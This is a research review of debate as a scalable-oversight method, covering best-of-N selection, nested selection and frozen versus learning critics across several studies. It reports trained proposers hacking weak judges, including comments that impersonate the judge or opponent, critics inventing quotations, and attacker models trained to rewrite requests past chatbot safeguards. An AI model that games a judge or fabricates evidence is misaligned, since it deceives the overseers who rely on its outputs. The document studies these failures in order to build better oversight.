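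### Selecting on both sides at once

Experimenters often apply best-of-N to both debaters. If each side selects against the other's unselected policy, this amounts to one simultaneous step of best response, although it can look like self-play. With base policies p₀ for the proposer and c₀ for the critic, the new proposer p₁ is approximately a best response to c₀, and the new critic c₁ is approximately a best response to p₀. In the debate, p₁ then faces c₁, which was not used to select it. Equilibrium would require p₁ and c₁ to be best responses to each other.

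The four-cell game shows how far apart best response and equilibrium can be. If an honest proposer and a generic critic both make a full best response at the same moment, the proposer switches to the false answer and the critic switches to checking. This gives a payoff of 0.2, the proposer's worst in the table. Raising N doesn't help, since it only produces a better response to a strategy the opponent has already abandoned.

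A second simultaneous step would reach the equilibrium in this game, because the proposer would return to honesty and the critic would keep checking. In the game with the rhetorical critic from the previous section, four such steps lead back to the starting pair.

The order of turns matters somewhat, because a critic that reads the selected proposal before drafting its candidates is responding to the real proposal. But the proposal was still selected as if the critic would not select among its own candidates. Nested best-of-N corrects this by letting the critic select before each proposal is scored.

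### Khan and colleagues: a placeholder opponent

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, but the judge couldn't. Each debater was assigned one of two answers and had to defend it over three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 150 words. A tool marked which quotations came from the story.

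To select a speech, the experimenters showed each candidate to GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story either, beside the fixed reply "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The score was the log probability that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer. In one of the paper's examples, two candidates had winning probabilities of 99.98% and 95%. Both look like near-certain wins against an opponent who offers no argument, and selection depends on the small gap between them. From the second round on, the transcript also included the opponent's real earlier speeches, so a debater could select a good reply to those speeches but couldn't take into account the one the opponent was about to give.

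Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models, with N up to 32. Some debaters also revised their speeches after criticism. The debaters were rated by Elo, the system used for chess players. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rating rose with N up to 16 and then levelled off, possibly because the researchers also raised the sampling randomness at 32. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. With best-of-16 debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate.

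The same kind of selection was also run on consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. There, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. So the benefit in debate didn't come from persuasiveness alone, and something about having a second speaker mattered.

In 2024, NYU's Alignment Research Group built 16 debaters from smaller open models. It replaced the placeholder with two simulated opponent speeches and paired every candidate with each of them, which comes closer to a response to the opponent's actual policy. Judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill, but it also rose with skill in baselines where the models had learned to argue alone, so the adversarial part may not have caused the increase. The baselines may have matched debate because each side gave only one speech and had no chance to rebut the other.

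Khan and colleagues describe their result as "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information under optimal play. In their error analysis, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and the story often contained a passage that would have settled the question. A debater that overlooks a winning move isn't playing a best response, so these debates weren't at equilibrium. Better play by the honest side would have raised accuracy, but the dishonest side may also have overlooked good moves, which are harder to find by rereading the story.

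### Kenton and colleagues: no opponent in the scoring

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, run at Google DeepMind two years before the training runs described earlier. The test covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of varying strength.

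They used best-of-4 and left both the judge and the opponent out of the scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four speeches and then, in a separate prompt, picked the most persuasive. They had no access to the model's log probabilities and considered it more principled to compare the candidates with each other than with a dummy argument. The selected speech is therefore a response to the debater model's own idea of what is persuasive, which may differ from what persuades a weaker judge.

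Cutting the number of samples from four to one didn't substantially reduce judge accuracy, although best-of-4 seemed to raise the debaters' Elo rating. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is meant to approximate training. The sign seems very mild, because even with a perfect scorer, best-of-4 shifts a model's output distribution by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence and beats a single sample at most 80% of the time, and the scorer in this experiment wasn't the judge.

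Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was clear only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and was small or absent on the others.

In a variant called open debate, one debater argued for the answer that the model would have given if asked directly. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it was wrong, the judge noticed much more often than in the matching version of consultancy. But the model didn't choose its answer based on what would win, so selection could change how a debater argued but not which answer it defended. The same was true in the study by Khan and colleagues. The shift from 10% to 65% false answers in the four-cell game therefore couldn't have happened in either study.

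### What these experiments can show about equilibrium

Kenton and colleagues note that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have converged in training, which theirs had not. Neither study measured how much a debater could gain by adapting to its selected opponent, so neither can show that a pair of debaters was close to equilibrium.

Both studies do bear on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because their debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as the debaters improved, as one would hope to see on the way to an honest equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues found a less clear trend. The advantage perhaps grew slightly on tasks with a hidden text, but it showed no consistent pattern on the others.

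The advantage may partly reflect the base models. Developers had already trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues report that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Best-of-16 can make a skilful lie at most 16 times as likely, so if the base model almost never writes one, selection will almost never find it. There is a hint of this in the consultancy results, where selection improved the consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models started out poor at arguing for falsehoods and so had more to gain.

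## Does optimising the critic as well change which answers win?

Khan and colleagues used a placeholder sentence for the opponent when they selected a debater's speeches. Nested best-of-N instead uses a real critic, which chooses among several critiques of each answer before the experimenter scores that answer. Arcadia Alignment ran this procedure in 2026 with strong debaters and weaker judges, in the study by Gould and colleagues mentioned earlier. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

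### Nested best-of-N, step by step

For each question, the procedure builds a tree of possible debates and then evaluates it from the last move back to the first.

1. The proposer model writes N solutions, and the critic model writes M critiques of each one.
2. The judge reads every solution x together with every critique y of it, and its verdict gives the payoff u(x, y).
3. For each solution, the critic makes a best-of-m selection from the M critiques, where the best critique is the one with the lowest payoff. The expected payoff after this selection is the solution's score.
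4. The proposer makes a best-of-n selection from the N solutions, using those scores.
5. The experimenter compares the solutions with the known answer and calculates how likely the selected one is to be correct. This is the proposer accuracy.

The capital letters are the pool sizes, and the lowercase letters n and m set how strongly each side selects. The rank formula from the previous section gives the selection probabilities directly, so one pool is enough to try every combination of n and m. An experimenter can then strengthen the critic without changing the proposer, which is hard to do cleanly in a training run.

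Write P_m(y | x) for the probability that the critic selects critique y of solution x. The solution's score is

V_m(x) = sum over y of P_m(y | x) u(x, y).

With m = 1 the critic doesn't select at all, and the score is a plain average over all M critiques. As m grows, the score approaches the minimum over y of u(x, y). As n grows too, the proposer's choice approaches the solution that reaches

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)),

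which is the minimax choice among the sampled texts. If the proposer may answer the critique, the tree gets a third layer. The proposer selects the rebuttal with the highest payoff, then the critic selects a critique in view of those rebuttals, then the proposer selects a solution. The limit is a maximum of a minimum of a maximum. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it finds the minimax value of any finite zero-sum game in which the players take turns and see all earlier moves.

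One advantage of the nested procedure over training is that the critic selects a reply to every solution in the pool, including those the proposer will hardly ever choose. A trained critic may get little practice against such solutions. But with m and n around ten, the result is still some way from the true minimum and maximum.

### The experiment and its results

In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open-weight model, judged. Arcadia Alignment also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges.

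The 28 questions came from three sets with answers that a computer can check. Ten came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. In miniF2F-Lean, the solver has to prove a theorem in the formal language Lean. Each question was chosen because Sonnet 4.6 had solved it in one to four of eight attempts, which left room to improve.

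For each question, the debaters wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. Each further round would multiply the number of calls. To keep costs down, the debaters worked without hidden reasoning. This probably handicapped the critics, which often listed two or three supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, by which point the judge was less likely to believe them.

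Without a critic in the tree, selecting answers by the judge's score raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, however, the judge accepted more of the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Choosing among ordinary samples was enough to produce this judge hacking.

An unselected critic largely fixed this problem. On the programming and Lean problems, the judge accepted fewer solutions and the proposer's selections were more often right. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On the Lean problems, it lowered accuracy and the judge accepted more solutions.

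Arcadia Alignment then let the critic choose the best of ten critiques. Proposer accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets, and choosing the best of ten rebuttals made no clear difference either.

Several checks left this pattern in place:

- Extra rounds also mean extra text, so the team gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On Lean, the extra thinking did better than debate.
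- The trends were similar on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved sometimes but not always, although rebuttals helped more on the grid puzzles.
- On the programming problems, the team let the judge reason before its verdict and averaged eight verdicts per transcript. The lone proposer became more accurate, because the judge was harder to fool, but selecting critiques and rebuttals still added nothing clear.

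The null result is statistically weak. On the programming problems with rebuttals, critic selection looked mildly helpful once the proposer was selecting hard. The team repeatedly resampled the questions, solutions and critiques to check whether this effect was real, but the 95% intervals were too wide to tell. Harder selection makes the estimates noisier, because a best-of-ten choice from 50 critiques spreads its weight over the equivalent of only about ten of them. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. If a single programming problem goes from always wrong to always right, the average over ten problems rises by ten points. With this much noise, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit or harm from critic selection.

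### How selection can change the scores but not the winner

The four-cell game from the introduction can produce a null result even when critic selection works as intended. In that game, honesty is the better answer if the critic checks carefully in more than a third of debates.

Suppose an unselected critic makes a careful check 20% of the time. The false answer then scores 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.76 and the honest one 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the false answer wins. Now let the critic write two critiques and keep the one with the lower payoff. The chance that at least one is a careful check is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, just above the one-third at which the two answers score the same. The false answer now scores 0.648 and the honest one 0.664, so the honest answer wins.

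This small change in scores has a large effect on which answer the proposer gives. The best-of-10 proposer from the previous section gives the false answer 65% of the time against the unselected critic, but almost never against a critic that picks the better of two critiques.

When the critic already checks 40% of the time, the honest answer leads by 0.66 to 0.62 before any selection. Choosing the best of ten critiques widens the lead to 0.60 against 0.20 but doesn't change the ranking, so the proposer selects the same answers.

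| Share of critiques that check | Honest, average critique | False, average critique | Honest, best of ten critiques | False, best of ten critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Critic selection changes the winner only in the middle row. In this game, choosing among ten critiques reverses the order when the critic's checking share is between about 4% and 33%. Outside that range, an experimenter who measured only proposer accuracy would find no effect, because an ordinary critic is good enough above it and even the selected critic is too weak below it.

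Many of Arcadia Alignment's questions were probably in the upper region. For the programming problems, it prompted the critic to trace the code on small inputs and edge cases, to give a concrete failing input if possible, and never to concede. The critic was also a stronger model than the judge, and an ordinary critique from such a model is often already a careful check.

### Counterexamples within and out of reach

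The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting the critique did raise proposer accuracy. On these problems, a critic could show that a program was wrong by calculating a numerical counterexample, but the calculation was at the limit of its ability, so only some critiques contained one.

One of the five problems asks for a program that calculates the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a network of N arms of length M that meet in the middle. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, thought the formula matched each of them, and insisted that it must fail somewhere else. The judge still gave the proposer 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic reported that the correct answer for two arms of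 length one was 4, while the formula gave 6, and the proposer's payoff fell to zero.

The formula does fail on that input, but the correct answer is 5, not 4, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The weak critique had tried the same input but got 6, which agreed with the formula. Both critiques miscalculated, and selection favoured the one whose error left a mismatch with the formula. The verdict was right, though a judge that answers with a single word had little chance of noticing the critique's error.

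On another problem, critic selection lowered accuracy. The proposer's program looked for the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine, using a search method that is reliable only when the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. The strongest critique pointed out this weakness and included two numerical examples, but the program handled both correctly. If no critique in the pool contains a working counterexample, critic selection can only favour critiques that lower the judge's score in other ways, which may hurt correct solutions as much as wrong ones.

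### Averaging critiques or picking the harshest

In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, each solution's score under the "unselected" critic was an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up comment on the study separates the effect of averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques from the effect of picking the critique that lowers the score most. Averaging had a large effect on accuracy, while picking the harshest critique added very little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

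The four-cell game shows why averaging alone can help the honest answer so much. If the critic checks in half of its critiques, the honest answer has the higher expected score, 0.65 to 0.55. But with only one critique per answer, the false answer scores higher half the time, whenever its critique is generic. With 50 critiques per answer, it scores higher only about 2% of the time. The critic is no harsher, so the improvement comes entirely from a less noisy score.

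Averaging over critiques helps only if the average critique ranks the answers correctly. When the critic checks 20% of the time, the false answer has the higher expected score, so averaging more critiques makes the wrong ranking more certain. Only harsher critiques can reverse that ranking. The large effect of averaging is therefore some evidence that Arcadia Alignment's critics were mostly good enough without selection.

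In the follow-up, scoring by debate also did about 20 points better than majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common. This surprised the author, because in other recent work more elaborate ways of combining answers had done no better than a simple vote.

These results may overstate how well an unselected critic works as a training signal. In their training runs, Kenton and colleagues gave each sampled solution a single critique, so their eight verdicts per debate reduced the judge's noise but not the critic's. Training averages over many updates, so some of the critic's noise eventually cancels out, but this takes more steps.

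### When an unselected critic helps a weaker judge

A critic that doesn't select its speeches isn't always useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when such a critic improves the judge's verdicts. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same model family, on programming problems and on puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither side selected its speeches. Their second write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of models and task.

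The scores below measure the judge's accuracy, not the proposer's. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who accepts everything does badly.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | With one critique | With critique and rebuttals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
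| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

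One critique raises the score by 7 to 19 points in four of the eight rows and changes it by about two points or less in the other four. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare debate with consultancy, in which the proposer also makes speeches in favour of its own answer. For the gpt-oss models on mathematics, those speeches lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate did little more than reverse that drop.

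Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. In the first paper's five pairings, it also helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, checked for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. The same two pairings met neither condition, so we can't tell from this evidence which condition matters more.

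Where the critic did help, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The rate of wrong answers accepted was 7 to 10 points lower than in consultancy, while judges rejected correct answers about as often. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most when verdicts serve as rewards, because it teaches the proposer to repeat them.

Rebuttals added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' debates, although they helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's three task sets. Part of the difference may be that Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every solution, including correct ones, which gave the proposer false objections to answer. One commenter complained that a critic that can agree is more like an overcomplicated grader than an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates weren't adversarial.

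That freedom also limits what their results imply about critic selection. Even the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing relied heavily on the critic, with recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, although the questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too. A critic that picks the most damaging of ten critiques will often attack a correct answer, and a judge that relies this heavily on the critic would have trouble detecting the error.

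### Stronger pressure than best-of-ten

A critic that looks good enough at best-of-ten may be inadequate in training. Arcadia Alignment argues that its selection pressure was substantial, because the proposer's win rate often rose by more than 20 points and judge hacking appeared in some settings. But it also suggests that selecting the critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the unselected critic. Some of its accuracy curves were starting to bend downwards when the proposer's selection stopped at best-of-20.

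A variation on the four-cell game shows how much this could hide. Suppose the critic checks most answers 40% of the time, so that honesty wins by 0.66 to 0.62. One unusual kind of false answer is harder to recognise, and the critic checks it only 20% of the time, so it scores 0.76. If the base model writes this kind of answer once in 1,000 samples, a best-of-10 proposer selects it about 1% of the time, and the proposer looks accurate. A fully trained best response would give that answer every time. If the critic picked the best of ten critiques, the same answer would score only 0.28. Critic selection would therefore reduce how often the proposer gives this answer by about one percentage point in the best-of-N experiment, but by nearly 100 points in training.

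Selecting speeches has more effect on harder tasks. In an earlier study from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose the best of four speeches while their answers stayed the same, with GPT-5-mini as the debater and GPT-5-nano as the judge. On ARC-AGI puzzles, where the debaters were often wrong, selection raised the accuracy of verdicts in the proposer-critic format from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming problems that the models already mostly solved, selection slightly favoured consultancy. Both debaters selected their speeches, so the critic's share of the gain is unknown, but an effect of this size makes it harder to conclude that optimising arguments is pointless.

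Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't become more common on the next. Training changes the model's weights, so a trick can spread to other questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time.

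*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that critics trained alongside a generator are more effective than fixed ones. The generator wrote biographies and code, and the critic named one point on which the output was likely to fail, such as a wrong date or a test case. The objective has the same maximum-of-a-minimum form as nested best-of-N, but the payoffs differ. An external validator, such as a program that runs the proposed test, decides whether the critic is right, so the critic can't gain from a persuasive false objection. In debate it can, so the benefit of optimising the critic depends on the judge. Even so, in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a model as judge, training against a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic.

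## What happens when debaters are trained against a frozen opponent instead of a learning one?

Unlike best-of-N selection, training changes a model's weights, so each update changes the model that plays the next debate. If the opponent is frozen, the proposer can spend the whole run learning that one opponent's weaknesses. In experiments with code, board games and chatbot safety, training against an opponent that also learns has mostly worked better. In debate itself, the only evidence against frozen critics is one sentence about some preliminary runs.

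### A fixed target and a moving one

When the critic is frozen at c₀, the proposer's expected reward is u(p, c₀), which depends only on its own policy p. The problem is stationary, so a rising reward means progress towards a best response. If the critic also learns, the expected reward at step t is u(p, c_t), and a strategy that wins debates early in training may lose them later.

The four-cell game from the introduction shows how much the critic's learning speed matters. Let x be the share of debates in which the proposer gives the false answer, and q the share in which the critic checks. Replicator dynamics, a simple model of learning, changes the log-odds of each choice at a rate proportional to its advantage in payoff:

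d/dt log(x/(1 − x)) = 0.2 − 0.6q

d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = k (0.1 + 0.6x)

The right side of the first equation is what the proposer gains by lying instead of being honest. The bracket in the second is the amount by which checking lowers the payoff, and k is the critic's learning speed relative to the proposer's. The critic's incentive to check is 0.7 against a proposer that always lies and 0.1 against an honest one, so the critic learns fastest when the proposer lies most.

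Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant during training:

0.1 log x − 0.7 log(1 − x) − (0.2 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q))/k

The share of false answers stops growing once q reaches 1/3, and this formula gives the share at that point. Suppose that at the start, 10% of the proposer's answers are false and the critic checks 20% of the time.

| Critic's learning speed | Highest share of false answers |
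| --- | --- |
| Same as the proposer's | 12% |
| One tenth | 30% |
| One hundredth | 98% |
| Zero (frozen) | 100% |

Any critic that learns at all eventually makes this proposer honest, but if the critic learns very slowly, the proposer first learns to lie almost every time. Reward is a misleading sign of honesty here, because the proposer's payoff rises from 0.69 to 0.76 as it becomes dishonest against the frozen critic, but ends at 0.60 against a learning critic, where the proposer ends up honest.

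### Early training runs

The first two published attempts to train language models as debaters used self-play. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described one in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). A model based on Claude 2 argued both sides of reading-comprehension questions about a passage hidden from the judge. Each side wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's. The reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Both arguments came from the current model, so every update changed the debater and its opponent together.

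Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. The judge was also learning from the correct answers, and in 50 steps its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from the judge learning to read the arguments better.

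Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, froze the judge before debate training began. They first trained their debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on transcripts of other debates. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of recorded texts to make the better one more likely.

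1. The current model debates itself. Whenever one chosen side has a turn, it writes two speeches instead of one, and the debate continues separately from each.
2. A speech's score is the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the branches that follow from the speech.
3. The difference between two scores sets how strongly the model should prefer one speech, by the formula σ(7(r₀ − r₁)), where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 0.7 and 0.5, for instance, give a target preference of 80%.
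4. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds, and training starts again from the original model on the whole collection.

In each of the two training rounds, the opponent's speeches are recorded before the model trains, so each round approximates a penalised best response to past opponents. In live self-play, by contrast, the opponent has the same weights as the debater at every step. The opponent in the first round is the original model, and in the second it is a mixture of the original and its successor. This somewhat resembles fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

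The final debater beat the original in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. But the debaters hardly needed to answer each other, since the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two sets of speeches written without seeing the other side's. When speeches respond so little to the opponent, it may not matter much whether that opponent is still learning.

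### Training both roles against a frozen judge

Radhakrishnan and Arnesen's team assigned each side an answer, so training could improve the arguments but not the model's own choice of answer. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the proposer chose its own answer. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions were competition mathematics problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On its own, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

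A single model played both roles under different prompts. The proposer's reward was its share r of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. Each batch contained turns from both roles, which updated the same weights. To train a particular turn, the model generated the earlier turns once, then sampled several versions of that turn and continued the debate from each to the end. Differences in reward could then guide the model towards better versions.

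The baseline removed the critic and rewarded the proposer for convincing the judge directly. Another run replaced the judge with the true answers to give an approximate upper limit.

| Source of reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with a learning critic | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit (0.021 of 0.047). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The figures combine three baseline runs and four debate runs, while the upper limit comes from a single run.

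The larger benefit of a learning critic appeared after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to the true answers, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a learning critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the later collapse matters more than the two extra points.

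Slower learning may explain part of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level for the remaining 60%. If debate had only slowed the baseline down, accuracy should have started to decline before training ended.

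In another set of runs, the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline then quickly hacked the judge. Adding a critique helped, and letting the proposer answer it helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

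### When the learning critic wins too easily

A learning critic also learns to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues write on Google DeepMind's alignment blog that accuracy also collapsed in these runs. This is probably because the proposer gets the same reward for right and wrong answers when the critic wins regardless, so training doesn't favor the right ones.

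Capping the length of the critiques prevented this. The critic still used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic during training because they use only the proposer's first answer at deployment. But they worry that a limit tight enough to stop the hacking may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

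A frozen critic wouldn't learn any of these tricks, but it also wouldn't lose its initial bad habits. Early in training, the learning critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Prompts that told the proposer to give wrong answers also soon lost their effect, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Rewards override instructions only in a model that is still learning, so a frozen critic keeps following its initial prompt.

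### One sentence about frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues tried using frozen models, called through an API, as critics. These runs did about as well as the baseline without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "co-training Bob with Alice is essential", where Bob is the critic and Alice is the proposer.

The paper gives very little detail to support such a strong conclusion. The same sentence also covers runs in which the judge could declare a draw. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the frozen critics and doesn't name the models, their prompts or the number of runs. Nor does it say whether "worse" refers to the peak or the end of training. A critic that was weaker than the judge or had no word limit could have failed for reasons unrelated to being frozen.

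The same paper gives more detail on the reverse arrangement, in which the proposer was frozen and the critic learned from the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the model could become better at recognising errors, but even with the true answers it didn't quickly learn to convince this judge.

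### Frozen critics with an outside referee

Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their study of biographies and code. They trained one generator alongside a learning critic and another against a frozen one, using an external check to determine whether the critic had found a real error.

On biographies, the generator trained against the frozen critic got 82.5% of its facts right, compared with 81.7% for the one trained against the learning critic, but it did so by writing less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the other generator reached 21.6. Writing less is a good response to a critic that must find a specific error to win, and this scoring rule doesn't penalise it. The frozen critic also became less accurate at spotting errors. By round 16, the checker found that around 80% of the facts it called suspicious were true, compared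 with about 60% for the learning critic.

On code, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the benchmark's programming problems, and the one trained against the learning critic solved 93.3%, both up from 91.5% at the start. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the two generators differ by only two problems.

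The falling detection rate is better evidence than the final scores because it shows the generator's output shifting away from what the frozen critic could catch. In debate, a frozen critic could become outdated in the same way, while a learning critic could maintain its win rate by finding bugs or by fooling the judge.

### Fixed opponents in games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a simple form of poker, a negotiation game, and noughts and crosses. They compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.

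| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Self-play win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of Gemini's habits, but a player that was getting better in general would also win more. Their stronger evidence is that the gains from training against fixed models levelled off, and that this training improved performance on other reasoning tests less than self-play did. With self-play on all three games, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight such tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

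The learning signal also differs, as the table shows. A model that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Self-play in a symmetric game avoids this by keeping the win rate near one half, where outcomes vary most.

That advantage doesn't automatically carry over to proposer-critic debate. The two roles have different tasks, and the critic sees the proposer's answer before it writes, so sharing weights doesn't balance the game. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate. Liu, Yu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because moving first is an advantage in some of their games. They solved it by measuring each reward against the average for that role. Without this correction, their models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

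Fixed rules set the rewards in these games, so a player can exploit its opponent but can't win by persuading a judge. The plateau is relevant to debate as evidence about stale opponents, but not about judge hacking.

### Fixed and learning attackers

The opponent in safety training is more like a critic. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and a defender, which replies. A separate model labels whether the request and the reply were harmful and whether the defender refused. Half of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

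The comparison defender learned from a fixed set of attacks. The figures below are the share of adversarial attacks that produced a harmful reply from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both trained versions had the same kind of extra conversation training.

| Test set | Before training | Fixed attacks | Learning attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
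| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that training against a learning attacker improved results by a further 17.33% across their safety tests. The defender trained on fixed attacks became almost perfect against them, so its weakness showed only on new attacks.

They also froze the defender and trained an attacker against it. That attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% when the defender was also learning. A best response doesn't need to be varied, because an attack that works on a frozen defender will keep working.

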